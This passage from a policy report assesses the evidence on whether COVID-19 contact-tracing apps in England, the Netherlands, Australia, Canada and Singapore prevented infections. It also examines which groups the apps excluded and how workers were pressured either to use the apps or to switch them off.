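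The other method did not need any of these assumptions. Wymant and colleagues compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar case rates before the app launched, and adjusted for poverty, local income and how rural each area was. For every extra percentage point of the population using the app, an area had 2.3 percent fewer cases. An area with 28 percent uptake would have about 26 percent fewer cases than one with 15 percent, the level below which they assumed no benefit. Across England and Wales, this came to 594,000 prevented cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 317,000 to 914,000. The two countries recorded 1.9 million cases in the same period.

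This comparison is weak because people who install a tracing app may also be more careful in other ways. Wymant and colleagues checked the months before launch and found that areas that later used the app more already had different case rates. This link disappeared when they compared only areas with similar earlier case rates. That removes differences that existed before launch, but not those that arose afterwards, for instance if careful areas reacted more strongly to the winter wave. The researchers thought the truth most likely lay between their two estimates.

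From 29 October 2020, a new version of the app sent 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user, which allowed a further check on the app's effect. The effect estimated by comparing neighbouring areas then became 2.4 times as large, as one would expect if the warnings were preventing cases. The model's estimate necessarily rose too, because it multiplies by the number of warnings. In all the alternative versions of the area comparison, higher uptake went with fewer cases over the whole period, but results for the weeks before the change differed. In one version, higher uptake went with slightly more cases in those weeks, and in another the app's effect was larger before the change than after it. The check therefore supports a real effect but provides little information about its size.

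Ferretti and Wymant, two of the evaluators, had helped make the case for contact-tracing apps in 2020. Several of their co-authors worked on the app's data or for companies hired by the health department, which ran the app and paid for part of the research. The evaluators disclosed these ties, published their code and stated that the funders had no role in the analysis. Their assumptions still deserve more scrutiny than those of an independent study would.

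Kendall and colleagues, some of them from the same group, extended the model to the app's first year. In that time users reported 2.1 million positive tests through the app, and it sent 7 million warnings. They estimated that these warnings prevented about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospitalisations and 9,600 deaths.

Their method was more cautious than the earlier one in some respects. It credited the app only with changes in behaviour before a person learned of the risk in some other way, such as from symptoms or a friend. It assumed that a warning cut a user's risky contacts by 60 percent until mid-May 2021 and by 40 percent after that, when rules and public opinion had changed. But the researchers had little data on either point. They also could not repeat the comparison of neighbouring areas, because people travelled more once restrictions eased and areas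 differed in immunity after vaccination and earlier infections. They therefore had no second method for checking the figure of 1 million.

There is better evidence that the warnings reached the right people. On most days, the odds of reporting a positive test were at least three times as high for recently warned users as for other users. In May 2021, when few people were infected, they were 77 times as high.

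### Australia: counting the contacts one by one

Australia's COVIDSafe app relied on health officials to warn people. When a user tested positive, officials received a list of the phones that had been nearby and called their owners. Researchers could therefore compare the app's list with the contact tracers' own list, person by person. In *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers*, Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2022) did this for all 619 people over the age of 12 who had COVID-19 in New South Wales between May and November 2020. They also interviewed the contact tracers.

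Only 137 of the 619 had used the app, according to the Australian Computer Society's *What did the 10m COVIDSafe app actually achieve*. It had detected 205 contacts, of whom 79 met the official definition of a close contact. Contact tracers had already found all but 17 of those 79. The app detected only 15 percent of the close contacts in the comparison. The 17 made up 0.07 percent of all close contacts that the state recorded in those months, and finding them did not prevent any public exposures to the virus. The tracers also had to spend extra time working out which of the app's contacts were real.

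The Australian study is the most direct evidence on any of the apps because it needs no assumptions about quarantine or chains of infection, but it describes unusual conditions. If 17 people were 0.07 percent of the close contacts, tracers had recorded some 24,000, or about 40 per infected person. Wymant and colleagues reported that in England and Wales, manual tracers reached 1.8 contacts per infected person and the app reached 4.4. An app can add little when there are only a few hundred cases in six months and tracers have time to find nearly everyone. The study cannot show what COVIDSafe would have done in an outbreak that overwhelmed tracers.

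### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference between the British and Dutch figures is real. If 28 percent of people run an app, both people have it in 7.8 percent of encounters, three times the Dutch share. With the later British count of 23 percent, both have it in 5.3 percent of encounters, still twice the Dutch share. In New South Wales, only 22 percent of infected people had used COVIDSafe, although surveys put use in the general population at 44 percent.

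The apps also differed in speed. In England and Wales, people who booked a test through the app got the result on their phone and could agree at once to warn others. Kendall and colleagues reported that warnings then usually went out within four hours. Dutch users in the same months had to wait for the health service to call. The Dutch estimate also covers only a lockdown, when people seldom sat near the strangers whom manual tracing tends to miss. The British estimate for 2020 covers an autumn and early winter when a more infectious variant was spreading and each prevented infection could have led to many more.

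The rest of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A cut in R applies to every round of infection, so its effect on case numbers grows. After ten rounds, an R that is 0.3 percent lower leaves about 3 percent fewer new infections. The British estimates include these later cases, while the Australian study counted only contacts. The Dutch 0.3 percent and the British 594,000 cases therefore don't show that one app worked and the other did not.

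*The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the app prevented up to 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021. The estimate comes from the same kind of five-part model that Wymant and colleagues used, with the number of warnings and a range of plausible values as inputs. As in Britain, it depends on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning.

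Reviews that combine such studies have the same problem. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a systematic review of research from 2020 and 2021, concluded that digital tracing had cut R, infections and deaths by more than 60 percent. Of its 37 studies, 24 were models. Models from early in the pandemic often assumed higher uptake and shorter delays than any of the apps covered here achieved, so the 60 percent is better read as an estimate of what digital tracing might do under good conditions. An earlier review, cited in *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand*, found that 60 percent of studies judged the tools effective, but it counted a tool as effective if it worked technically or satisfied its users, even without evidence that it had slowed the virus. A year into the pandemic, AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* found the early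 results contradictory and doubted that countries could be compared well enough to reach an overall verdict.

Each method also leaves something out:

| Method | Where researchers used it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic, with the app added last | Netherlands | Whether people behaved as the modellers assumed |
| Warnings multiplied by estimated effects | England and Wales, Canada | How many warned people stayed home, or how far the virus would otherwise have spread |
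| Comparison of neighbouring areas | England and Wales | Whether areas with more users became more careful for other reasons |
| App's contacts checked against tracers' lists | New South Wales | The app's value when tracers cannot keep up |
| Reasons people gave when booking a test | Netherlands | Who would have got tested anyway, and who ignored a warning |

None of these studies could assign the app to areas at random, which Wymant and colleagues named as the main limitation of their own work. A government could have come close to this by releasing its app region by region in random order and comparing infections along the way. The Dutch trial in five regions was a small step in that direction, but it ran for less than two months before the national release.

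## Who was left out, and how was that found?

The count of active apps measured how many phones ran CoronaMelder but gave no information about their owners. People could be left out because they had no suitable phone, could not install or understand the app, or could not follow its advice, for example if staying home meant losing pay. Researchers have solid evidence on people without a suitable phone, some on people who struggled with the software, and very little on people who could not afford to follow the advice.

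### People without a suitable phone

The best figures come from Germany. Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 3,276 adults aged 18 to 77 in the week of June 2020 when the government released its Corona-Warn-App. About 92 percent used a smartphone, but only 85 percent had an iPhone or Android phone and usually carried it when they went out. Only 81 percent also knew how to install an app and switch on Bluetooth, or knew someone who could help. The 81 percent is a generous estimate, because the helper might not have been able to visit during a lockdown.

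Among people aged 60 to 77 with a health condition that made COVID-19 more dangerous, 61 percent had the phone and skills needed to use the app, compared with 91 percent of people under 60 without such a condition. Yet the share who could use the app and were willing to install it and follow its advice was slightly higher in the older group, at 36 percent against 31, so these totals alone would not have revealed the exclusion. Among those who could use the app, 59 percent of the older group were willing, compared with 34 percent of the younger group. The lack of phones and skills was therefore holding back the group with the most reason to want warnings. Four in five of the vulnerable people who could not use the app lived in households with less than €3,000 a month.

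Dutch surveys found a similar pattern. Ebbers and colleagues reported that 29 percent of people over 79 in the Lifelines cohort used CoronaMelder, compared with 45 percent of those aged 40 to 64, although the oldest group had the most favourable opinion of the app. Use also rose with education and income. In the LISS panel, 21.1 percent of people who had never used the app disagreed that they had a smartphone that could run it. Most non-users therefore had a suitable phone and had other reasons for not using the app.

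Smartphone use drops most steeply among the very old. For *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, Jones and Thompson (2021) surveyed 976 people in Wales in May 2020. More than 95 percent of people aged 55 or under used a smartphone, compared with 78 percent of those aged 76 to 85 and 40 percent of those over 85. When the researchers asked people who were unwilling to use a contact-tracing app what might change their minds, a phone or network connection was among the most common answers.

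The link with income and education appeared in several other countries, but not everywhere. *Drivers of downloading and reasons for not downloading COVID-19 contact tracing*, a survey of 4,503 Canadians, found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to have downloaded an app. *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*, a systematic review, cites a study in Singapore in which age mattered but education and household size did not.

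### People who could not install or understand the app

Only 68.4 percent of Dutch non-users expected to have enough technical knowledge to install CoronaMelder. Among users, 90 percent found it easy to use, and Ebbers and colleagues suggested that it might be easier than non-users feared. But these users had managed to get it working, so their answers are weak evidence of how non-users would have fared. Expectations also varied by background. In Lifelines, 40 percent of respondents with a Mediterranean or Arab background expected the app to take a lot of time and energy, compared with about a quarter of those with an Asian or European background.

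Researchers had to watch people use the apps to see where they got stuck. For *The Dutch COVID-19 Contact Tracing App (the CoronaMelder)* (2021), Bente, van 't Klooster and colleagues tested an early version of the app with 44 people in the Twente region in the summer of 2020. The participants included migrants, older adults, and young people with little schooling or an intellectual disability. Each thought aloud while doing tasks such as installing the app, receiving a warning, and sharing a key during a simulated call from a health worker.

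Most participants found the buttons easy to use, but the ideas behind them were harder. None of them, whatever their age or education, understood how near an infected person they had to be, and for how long, before the app would warn them. Many expected an alarm at the moment of contact. Other difficulties varied by group:

- Some older adults could not talk on the phone and operate the app at the same time, and English words such as "upload" confused them.
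- Migrants found the words too difficult and the texts too long, and asked for versions in languages such as English and Arabic.
- Young people with an intellectual disability followed the health worker's instructions without seeming to know what they were doing or what would happen next.
- Some young people with little schooling or an intellectual disability said they would not answer a call from a hidden number.

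The last of these also affected other people, because someone who did not take the health service's call could not share their key and warn anyone. The test came early enough for the developers to change screens between sessions. But the researchers recruited whoever was available. Most participants had a higher education, nearly all rated their digital skills as average or better, and nobody was over 79, so people with more serious difficulties were probably missing.

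### People who could not follow the advice

An exposure warning is of little use to someone who cannot afford to quarantine. Madianou (2020), in *A Second-Order Disaster?*, argued that digital technology was widening the inequalities of the pandemic, since people in manual and service jobs could not work from home and were dying at higher rates. Ten days of quarantine could cost them ten days' wages, while an office worker who could work from home might lose nothing.

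The studies of adherence did little to measure how many people could not afford to isolate. The Dutch figure for how many warned people always stayed home does not divide the rest into those who ignored the advice and those who could not afford to follow it. British governments evidently thought money mattered, because they paid people on low incomes to isolate (£500 in Wales). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store?* (2023) praised these payments but did not estimate how many more people stayed home because of them.

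In some cases money would not have been enough, because a person who shares a bedroom with ten others cannot keep away from them, whatever the app advises.

### Why surveys undercounted the excluded

CoronaMelder held no data on its users' age, income or language, so Ebbers and colleagues relied on surveys, mostly online ones. Relying on these surveys made it hardest to reach the people they most needed to hear from.

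Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people over 80 have a smartphone. If 25 percent of the owners answer an online survey but only 5 percent of the others do, the researchers receive 100 answers from owners and 30 from everyone else. They will report that 77 percent have a smartphone, when the true figure is 40 percent. Weighting by age does not correct this, because owners were more likely to answer than other people of the same age.

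Between 39 and 45 percent of Lifelines respondents under 80 said they used CoronaMelder, but the server's count came to only about 17 percent of the population, or roughly a fifth of adults even if no child had the app. Lifelines covered only the north of the country, and some respondents may have counted an app they had switched off, but such a large gap suggests that people who volunteer for online health surveys were unusually keen on the app. The 29 percent for people aged 80 and over is probably too high as well, perhaps by more than the other figures. The Welsh survey has the same weakness. Only 24 percent of those invited replied, all of them online, and about half of the cohort they came from had managerial or professional jobs.

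*Sociodemographic characteristics determine download and use of a Corona contact tracing app*, a German study based on an online panel, found that downloads rose with age, whereas the Dutch figure for the oldest group was low. The online sample may explain the difference, because the older people in such a panel already use the internet.

Blom and colleagues tried harder than most to avoid this bias. Their panel's organisers had recruited members offline, from address lists and population registers, and had given equipment to some households without a computer or internet access. The researchers also weighted the answers by how much people used technology. They still overestimated use of the app. By 10 July, 36 percent of the panel said they had installed it. People aged 18 to 77 make up about three-quarters of Germany's 83 million inhabitants, so this would mean about 22 million users, but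 according to the other German study, the app had been downloaded only 18 million times by the end of August. Blom and colleagues had warned that people who stay in an online panel for years are likely to be more interested in technology. Their survey also left out everyone over 77, about 9 percent of the population.

*Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* reports a survey of visitors to two hospital clinics in Singapore. The interviews were in person, so people without internet access could take part. But the researchers included only citizens and permanent residents, which left out the migrant workers whom the virus had hit hardest.

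### Tokens, paper and older phones

Singapore went furthest in helping people without phones. From 28 June 2020 it gave out the TraceTogether token, a small Bluetooth device that did the same job as the app. Vulnerable older people who were not digitally connected got the first tokens, according to *Seniors To Receive First Batch Of TraceTogether Tokens* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. In the autumn the government offered them to everyone. It had worried that too few people would want one, but a booth in a shopping mall ran out of its 762 tokens within 12 minutes, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2020).

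Chow, Lim and colleagues (2023) reported in *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* that TraceTogether had 5.95 million users by February 2022, of whom 724,594 had only a token. An app alone would have left out up to 12 percent of users. Some of these people owned a phone but preferred the token, so the number who needed a token was smaller.

The token was expensive to maintain. Its battery lasted four to six months, and the government had replaced 2.9 million tokens by September 2021, according to *TraceTogether Token Replacement (PQ Reply by Minister Josephine Teo)* (2021). *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026), a reply by Singapore's Ministry of Health to a member of parliament, puts the cost of the whole programme at about 180 million Singapore dollars, or some 30 dollars per user, most of it for tokens. The member had also asked how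 many cases only TraceTogether had found. The ministry could not say, because it had deleted the detailed records when it closed the programme. The deletion protected users' privacy, but it means nobody can check whether the tokens were worth the money. Chow and colleagues, several of whom worked for the government, counted warnings from the app and the token together, so their study does not show whether the tokens were worth it either.

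A token also suits a centralised system better than a decentralised one. In a centralised system, health workers could collect an infected person's token, read the contacts stored on it and call those people. CoronaMelder did the matching on each user's phone, so a Dutch token would have needed some other way to warn its owner.

Support for older phones would have helped fewer people. In Blom and colleagues' survey, about 8 percent of people had no smartphone, and another 3 percent had one that ran neither Apple's nor Google's software. They did not ask whether the software was recent enough to run the app, but thought that it was on most phones. They recommended giving devices and personal help to older people and poorer households.

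A paper document can replace an app that only shows proof, such as a vaccine pass. All four British governments issued passes on paper, so people without a phone could prove they had been vaccinated. Paper could not replace a contact-tracing app, because it cannot detect encounters, and the nearest substitute was a call from a manual contact tracer. The Dutch ministry required that CoronaMelder give its users no help that other people could not get without it. In practice the two services were unequal, because tracers never reached many of the people the app warned.

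### Singapore's migrant dormitories

Singapore released TraceTogether on 20 March 2020, and about a fifth of the population had downloaded it a month later, according to *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia* (Goggin, 2020). During that month, the virus was spreading through dormitories that housed about 323,000 migrant workers, mostly men from Bangladesh, India and China working in jobs such as construction. *Risk Communication and Community Engagement During the Migrant Worker COVID-19 Outbreak* describes purpose-built dormitories that housed up to 25,000 people, with six to 32 in each unit.

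*Measures to Contain the COVID-19 Outbreak in Migrant Worker Dormitories* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2020) reports that by mid-December, dormitory residents accounted for 54,505 of Singapore's 58,320 confirmed cases, although they made up only about 6 percent of its population. Blood tests showed that another 98,289 residents had been infected without a positive swab test, which brought the total to 47 percent of residents. The ministry learned the extent of infection by testing the workers, and a count of app users would not have shown it.

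The government required these workers to use the app only after the April peak. From 1 June, everyone living in a dormitory and all foreign workers in construction, shipyards and processing plants had to run TraceTogether, according to the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *New Resources to Provide Better Care for Migrant Workers*. Kaavya G (2020), a volunteer with the migrant workers' charity TWC2, pointed out that a simple smartphone could cost half a month's wages and that most of the required apps were in English. The government had eased some of these difficulties by giving workers free data SIM cards, and TraceTogether later became available in Bengali, Tamil and six other languages.

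Phones were also unsuitable because workers did not always carry them on building sites or in the dormitories. So from 18 October the government gave out more than 450,000 water-resistant tokens that workers could strap to their wrists, according to the *Joint MOM-BCA-EDB Press Release on Enabling Targeted Quarantining through Contact-Tracing Devices* (2020) from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower.

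The app failed to reach the people at highest risk when they most needed protection, and Madianou saw the dormitories as proof that technology cannot fix social inequality. But earlier access would not necessarily have prevented the outbreak. In a room of up to 32 people, nearly everyone is a close contact, and a warning doesn't give them anywhere else to sleep. *Lessons for future outbreaks from successful contact tracing systems in Asia* attributes the eventual containment to medical posts, targeted testing, isolation, immunity from earlier infections, and tracing methods adapted to the dormitories.

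### Harmed, or merely not helped?

Where an app was voluntary, people without it mostly lost a chance to benefit. They still had manual tracing, and they gained whenever a warned user stayed home and did not infect them. Their loss was small if the Dutch estimate of the app's effect is right, and larger if the British estimates are.

The loss was also uneven, because a warning mainly protects the people around the person who receives it, and older people often spend time with other older people. If the over-79s in Lifelines had met only one another, both people would have had the app in 8 percent of encounters, compared with 20 percent among those aged 40 to 64. The Ada Lovelace Institute also raised the possibility that governments had neglected manual tracing in favour of apps, which would have left non-users worse off than before. The cost of the app would not explain any such neglect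 in England, where it took £35 million of a £13.5 billion test-and-trace budget. The institute called for research into whether people without digital access had suffered worse health.

When work or entry depends on the app, a person without a phone loses wages or access at once, however well or badly the app controls the virus. Singapore's government recognised this for the general public and promised not to make TraceTogether compulsory for entering venues until everyone who needed a token could have one. It was less careful with the dormitory workers. In June 2020 the Ministry of Manpower (2020) listed downloading the app among the steps they had to complete before returning to work, more than four months before it began giving them tokens.

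## Were people pressed to use the apps, or not to use them?

Singapore's dormitory workers had to run TraceTogether before they could go back to work. India applied a similar rule to far more people on 1 May 2020, when its home ministry ordered all public and private employees to use Aarogya Setu, the national app, which collected locations as well as Bluetooth contacts. The head of each organisation had to ensure that every employee had it. In Noida, a city next to Delhi, the police announced that residents who had a smartphone but not the app could be fined or jailed for up to six months.

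Fewer than half of Indians owned a smartphone, so the order could not work as written. On 17 May the ministry softened it, requiring employers to make their best effort to have staff with compatible phones install the app. Staff no longer had a legal duty to install it, but they still faced de facto coercion, and those whose managers asked them to install it probably noticed little difference.

Singapore made contact tracing compulsory in stages, first in the dormitories and then for everyone else. In October 2020 the government announced that people would need the TraceTogether app or token to enter places such as shopping malls, workplaces and schools, and the rule took effect in May 2021. Nearly 80 percent of residents had joined by early January 2021, months before the rule took effect.

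Requiring people to use an app is attractive because the app's benefit grows with the square of its uptake. At 80 percent uptake, both people have the app in 64 percent of encounters. But an entry check only confirms that people have the app, and they can switch off Bluetooth once inside.

### Two bans on compulsion

The Dutch government thought compulsion would damage the app. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the explanatory memorandum sent to the lower house of parliament with the CoronaMelder law, argued that the app could work only if people trusted it and as many as possible joined voluntarily. The lower house, the data protection authority and the national human rights institute had all warned that third parties might demand the app, for instance at the entrance to a building. To prevent this, the law included what officials called the anti-misuse clause.

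The clause prohibited anyone from directly or indirectly obliging another person to use CoronaMelder or a comparable digital tool. Parliament then widened the wording by amendment. Staatscourant's *Tijdelijk besluit van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2020), a ministerial decree in the government gazette, quotes the amended text. Nobody could require another person to use the app, share information from it, or disclose whether it had sent a warning as a condition for entering a building, doing work, using a service, taking part in any kind of human contact, or gaining any advantage.

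So a restaurant owner could not reserve the terrace for app users, and a shop could not give them a discount. The ban also applied to employers, health insurers, schools and the health services, so it covered the demands at the door that Lanzing had imagined before the launch. The developers also made such demands harder to enforce by preventing users from taking a screenshot of a warning.

Breaking the ban was a criminal offence. The draft bill, printed in the Raad van State's *Tijdelijke wet notificatieapplicatie covid-19*, set a maximum of six months' detention or a fine of the third category, which was then €8,700. (The Raad van State is the Dutch government's highest legal adviser.)

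Australia had gone further in May 2020. Its privacy act for COVIDSafe made it an offence to require anyone to download the app, keep it running or upload its data. Employers could not dismiss or disadvantage staff for refusing, and businesses could not turn customers away or charge them more. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of 63,000 Australian dollars, or both.

### The ministry's own e-mails

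The first documented case of pressure in the Netherlands came from the health ministry, while the bill was still before parliament. On 18 August 2020 an official wrote to the association of meal delivery companies and suggested that it ask its couriers to download the app, but did not mention that use was voluntary. The newspaper NRC reported this on 8 September, and members of parliament questioned the minister two days later.

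De Jonge conceded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Graaf (ChristenUnie)* (2020) that the ministry should not have made the suggestion, because employers have authority over their staff. The ministry then checked its correspondence with all 116 organisations it had asked for help with publicity. It found that it had not stressed enough to two more of them, the postal company PostNL and the motoring association ANWB, that using the app was voluntary, and it contacted both to correct this.

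Another member, Kuiken, asked in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kuiken (PvdA)* (2020) whether an employer violates the law just by asking staff to use the app. In his answer to Van der Graaf, De Jonge said that an organisation could publicise the app through its own channels if it made clear that use was voluntary and did not ask people individually.

Like India's softened order, but on a smaller scale, this was a government's attempt to reach workers through their employers. The Dutch ministry had no bad intent and corrected itself within two weeks, but only because a newspaper had obtained the story. The evaluation team had not yet run any of its national surveys, and the telephone line for reporting misuse did not open until October.

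### A telephone line for reporting misuse

In the summer of 2020 officials had to decide who would enforce the clause. An options paper by VWS, the health ministry, assumed that inspectors would act only on complaints, so officials warned that the clause would probably go unenforced unless people had an easy way to reach a supervisor.

The paper compared three arrangements:

- Each sector's own inspectorate supervises the ban. The inspectors know their sector, but a member of the public has to work out which of them to call.
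- The health inspectorate, IGJ, handles everything. This gives the public one address, but the inspectorate would have to supervise sectors far outside health care.
- IGJ runs a single reporting line and passes each case to the right inspectorate.

In mid-July De Jonge chose the third option. How well the line worked depended on the inspectorates behind it. The labour inspectorate mattered most, because officials thought pressure from employers was one of the most likely kinds of misuse. The food safety authority would otherwise have shared the supervision, but it had already replied that it lacked both the staff and the expertise.

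The labour inspectorate was reluctant as well. According to an e-mail of 9 September, the health ministry's *quick scan UH toets corona app* (VWS, 2020), the inspectorate had no experience with criminal law, could refer only a limited number of cases a year to the public prosecutor, and doubted that it could be ready in time. The ministry offered money for extra staff and proposed to submit the cases to the prosecutor itself. It expected that inspectors could settle most reports with a conversation or a warning, because a motion from the VVD, a governing party, had asked for prosecution only where someone acted in bad faith.

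Two weeks later the ministry and the labour inspectorate still disagreed about who should write up the serious cases. According to VWS's *Inrichting Meldpunt Misbruik CoronaMelder ISZW* (2020), the health ministry saw collecting evidence and sending the prosecutor a report as part of supervision. The labour inspectorate saw this as enforcement and wanted to hand such cases back to IGJ. A warehouse worker's complaint would then have gone from IGJ to the labour inspectorate and back to IGJ, which had no expertise in warehouses. Talks between directors had failed, and officials asked their superiors to step in before the law took effect.

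They settled it slightly too late, because the decree that gave the labour inspectorate its powers under the clause appeared only on 16 October. The law had taken effect on 10 October and the line had opened on 12 October.

The line had a single telephone number and was open from nine to five on working days. According to *Melding bij gemeenten misbruik CoronaMelder*, instructions from the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), staff on the line phoned the responsible inspectorate or municipality to hand over the case. A municipality could then send an enforcement officer, or the mayor could speak to the shop or café owner. Three full-time staff were available to take calls, although the options paper had estimated that one would be enough.

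By 7 December, eight weeks after opening, the line had received only nine enquiries, according to IGJ's *Actualiteitenrapportage Inspectie Gezondheidzorg en Jeugd 7 december 2020* (2020). One concerned possible misuse, and IGJ passed it to the labour inspectorate. The bulletin does not describe the case or its outcome, and no later total seems to be public.

Nine enquiries could mean that hardly anyone was putting pressure on users, roughly as the ministry had expected, or that hardly anyone knew about the line. The ministry had decided to mention it only on websites and in explanatory texts and to leave it out of the publicity campaign, even though the campaign emphasised that use was voluntary. Dutch workers were willing to report other problems, and by mid-November the labour inspectorate had received about 6,000 reports about the coronavirus in workplaces.

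### What the survey panel found

The LISS panel surveyed the same representative group four times, so it did not depend on people knowing a telephone number. Ebbers and colleagues reported that the share of respondents who felt at least somewhat obliged to use the app fell from 26.1 percent shortly after the launch to 21.1 percent in March 2021. Van der Laan, van der Waal and de Wit describe that last survey, which 1,368 people answered, in *Eindrapportage CoronaMelder Evaluatie* (2021).

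The researchers asked the 288 people who made up the 21.1 percent where the obligation came from, and let them agree with more than one source. Of the 288, 250 (86.8 percent) saw using the app as a duty to society, 29 felt obliged by the government, 12 by an employer or client, and 11 by a school.

The official evaluation reported that 7.9 percent named an employer. That figure excludes the 137 people who answered that the question did not apply to them, presumably because many had no employer. The 12 people who named an employer are 4.2 percent of everyone who felt obliged and 0.9 percent of the whole panel.

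By coincidence the figure of 7.9 percent also appears in the answers to another statement, about feeling free to choose. Here it is the share of current users, 34 out of 433, who did not feel free to decide for themselves whether to use the app. The answers differed sharply between users and non-users:

| Agreed at least somewhat | Current users (433) | Former users (92) | Never used it (843) |
|---|---|---|---|
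| I feel obliged to use the app | 58% | about 10% | 3.3% |
| I do not feel free to choose whether I use it | 7.9% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| It irritates me that people are urging its use | 2.8% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| It makes me angry that people are urging its use | 2.1% | 13.0% | 25.0% |

More than half of users felt obliged to use the app, but only one in thirteen felt unfree. For most of them, the obligation was probably more like the one people feel to vote or give blood than like a manager's demand. Nearly half of users also thought that using the app made someone a good citizen, which fits this reading. Ebbers and colleagues concluded that the large majority of people who felt obliged felt a social obligation, and these results support that conclusion.

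The share of the whole panel who felt unfree was 10.8 percent in both January and March, although the sense of duty fell. It was higher among people who had never used the app than among current users, which is odd if the statement measures successful pressure to install it. Some of these non-users may have felt pressed and resisted, as the irritation in the table suggests. Others may have meant something else, but the researchers asked the follow-up question about sources only of people who felt obliged.

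These twelve people allow a rough check on the reporting line. If 0.9 percent of some 14 million Dutch adults felt obliged by an employer, that would be about 120,000 people. The true number is probably lower, because users were overrepresented in the panel, four of the twelve agreed only somewhat, and an estimate based on so few people could be off by half. Even a quarter of that estimate would be 30,000 people, while the line had recorded one possible case. The survey came three months after IGJ's count, and an employee can feel obliged without the employer having broken the law. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the line was missing most of the pressure it was meant to record.

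### Employers who wanted the app switched off

On 2 November 2020, three weeks after the launch, the newspaper Trouw reported that the trade unions CNV and FNV had received dozens of reports of employers telling staff not to install CoronaMelder, or to switch it off at work. The critics' letter of April had not predicted this kind of pressure. CNV's reports came mainly from shops and industry, and FNV's from public transport and health care, according to NL Times' *Employers discouraging use of Covid notification app, unions say* (2020).

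DutchNews.nl's *Employers advising workers to switch off corona app* (2020) describes internal memos in which employers advised staff to turn off Bluetooth during working hours. The bus company Qbuzz told its drivers in a circular that the app was imprecise and that a passenger at the back of the bus could set off a warning for the driver.

Employers' main motive was the cost of a ten-day quarantine. According to the employers' association AWVN, cited in an internal VWS media analysis of the same weekend, employers had to keep paying full wages to someone in quarantine but could not claim on absence insurance, which covered only people who were ill. Hans Biesheuvel, who chaired an association of small businesses, said the problem mostly affected firms with up to nine employees who could not work from home, such as painters, cleaners and lorry drivers. If two of a firm's nine painters received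 a warning after the same job, the firm lost more than a fifth of its workforce for ten days.

Employers could also argue that most of these absences were unnecessary. Ebbers and colleagues reported that, on average, 8 percent of tests taken after a CoronaMelder warning were positive, so about eleven in twelve tested employees had stayed home without being infected. The ministry's experiment had shown that Bluetooth signals could pass through a wall and set off a warning, though the researchers could not establish how often this happened. A driver behind a plastic screen might well receive warnings about people who posed little risk.

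For public health, the 8 percent mattered more. Bus drivers, shop assistants and care workers meet many strangers, whom contact tracers tend to miss. If these workers switched the app off during working hours, it stopped registering the encounters where it could add to manual tracing. It could then no longer warn them about an infected customer, or warn customers about an infected worker.

The evidence for all this is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because the two English-language reports and the ministry's media analysis all go back to one story in Trouw. Nobody published the unions' reports or checked them independently. "Dozens" is also a small number in a country with several million employees, although few employees would think of telling their union about such a thing. Health ministry (VWS) officials nevertheless accepted that some employers preferred staff not to use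 the app at work. In *Vraagstuk CoronaMelder*, an undated discussion paper from after the app had passed 4.5 million downloads, they gave the bus driver as an example and called the consequences for breaking chains of infection very worrying.

Britain had similar conditions during the "pingdemic" of July 2021, when businesses complained of staff shortages. A call from a manual contact tracer legally obliged people to isolate, but a warning from the app was only advice. On 20 July the business minister, Paul Scully, said on the radio that employers and employees could decide how to respond to a warning, and the prime minister's office corrected him the same day. Many people stopped using the tracing function that summer. Some may have done so on a manager's advice, but we cannot distinguish them in the app's data from people who were tired of the warnings.

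### Why the ban and the survey both missed this

The anti-misuse clause prohibited people from requiring others to use the app as a condition for something. It did not cover a manager who told drivers to switch the app off, because that manager was at most making non-use a condition. The reporting line had the same gap. VNG's instructions listed three forms of misuse: refusing someone entry because of what the app showed or because they would not show it, forcing someone to install it, and using authority or money to get someone to use it. A Qbuzz driver's complaint about the circular would not have fitted any of the three. Australia similarly made it an offence to require people to run COVIDSafe, but the offence did not cover requiring them to remove it.

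DutchNews.nl reported that Dutch companies were not allowed to forbid staff to install the app on their own phones. But most of the memos it described only contained managers' advice about Bluetooth, which is hard to prosecute.

A ban on discouragement would also have been difficult to draft, because there were good reasons to switch the app off for a while. The government itself had suggested in the draft bill that people might do so at home, to avoid warnings caused by an infected neighbour on the other side of the wall. Qbuzz made much the same argument about the back of the bus. A rule would have had to distinguish users who chose to pause the app from users who were pressured into it, and it is not clear how an inspector could have told them apart.

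Like the law, the panel's questions overlooked pressure not to use the app. Suppose a shop assistant deletes the app because her manager tells her to. When the survey asks whether she feels obliged to use CoronaMelder, she truthfully disagrees, and the researchers count her among the people under no pressure. They never ask her where the pressure comes from, because only people who feel obliged get that question. If many people were in her position, the share feeling obliged would fall, and pressure would appear to be easing.

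She might agree that she does not feel free to choose, since that statement applies both to pressure to use the app and to pressure not to use it. She could be among the 14 percent of former users who felt unfree. Without a follow-up question, van der Laan and colleagues could not distinguish her from a former user whose family kept urging her to reinstall it. The unions' reports had been public for more than four months by the last survey, but the survey questions about the source of an obligation still covered only pressure to use the app.

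The count of active apps would not have revealed the problem either. If someone switched off Bluetooth from nine to five, their phone probably still contacted the ministry's server every day, so the app would have counted as active. The British app recorded whether tracing was switched on, which revealed the drop in the summer of 2021, but not why it was off.

The unions found out because workers already brought them all kinds of complaints. Their proposals addressed the employers' motive. CNV and FNV wanted the government to compensate firms for quarantined staff, and FNV also wanted rapid tests so that employees who tested negative could return to work at once. The fifth-day test, available from 1 December, roughly halved the absence of those who tested negative.

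## How did health data reach the police and others?

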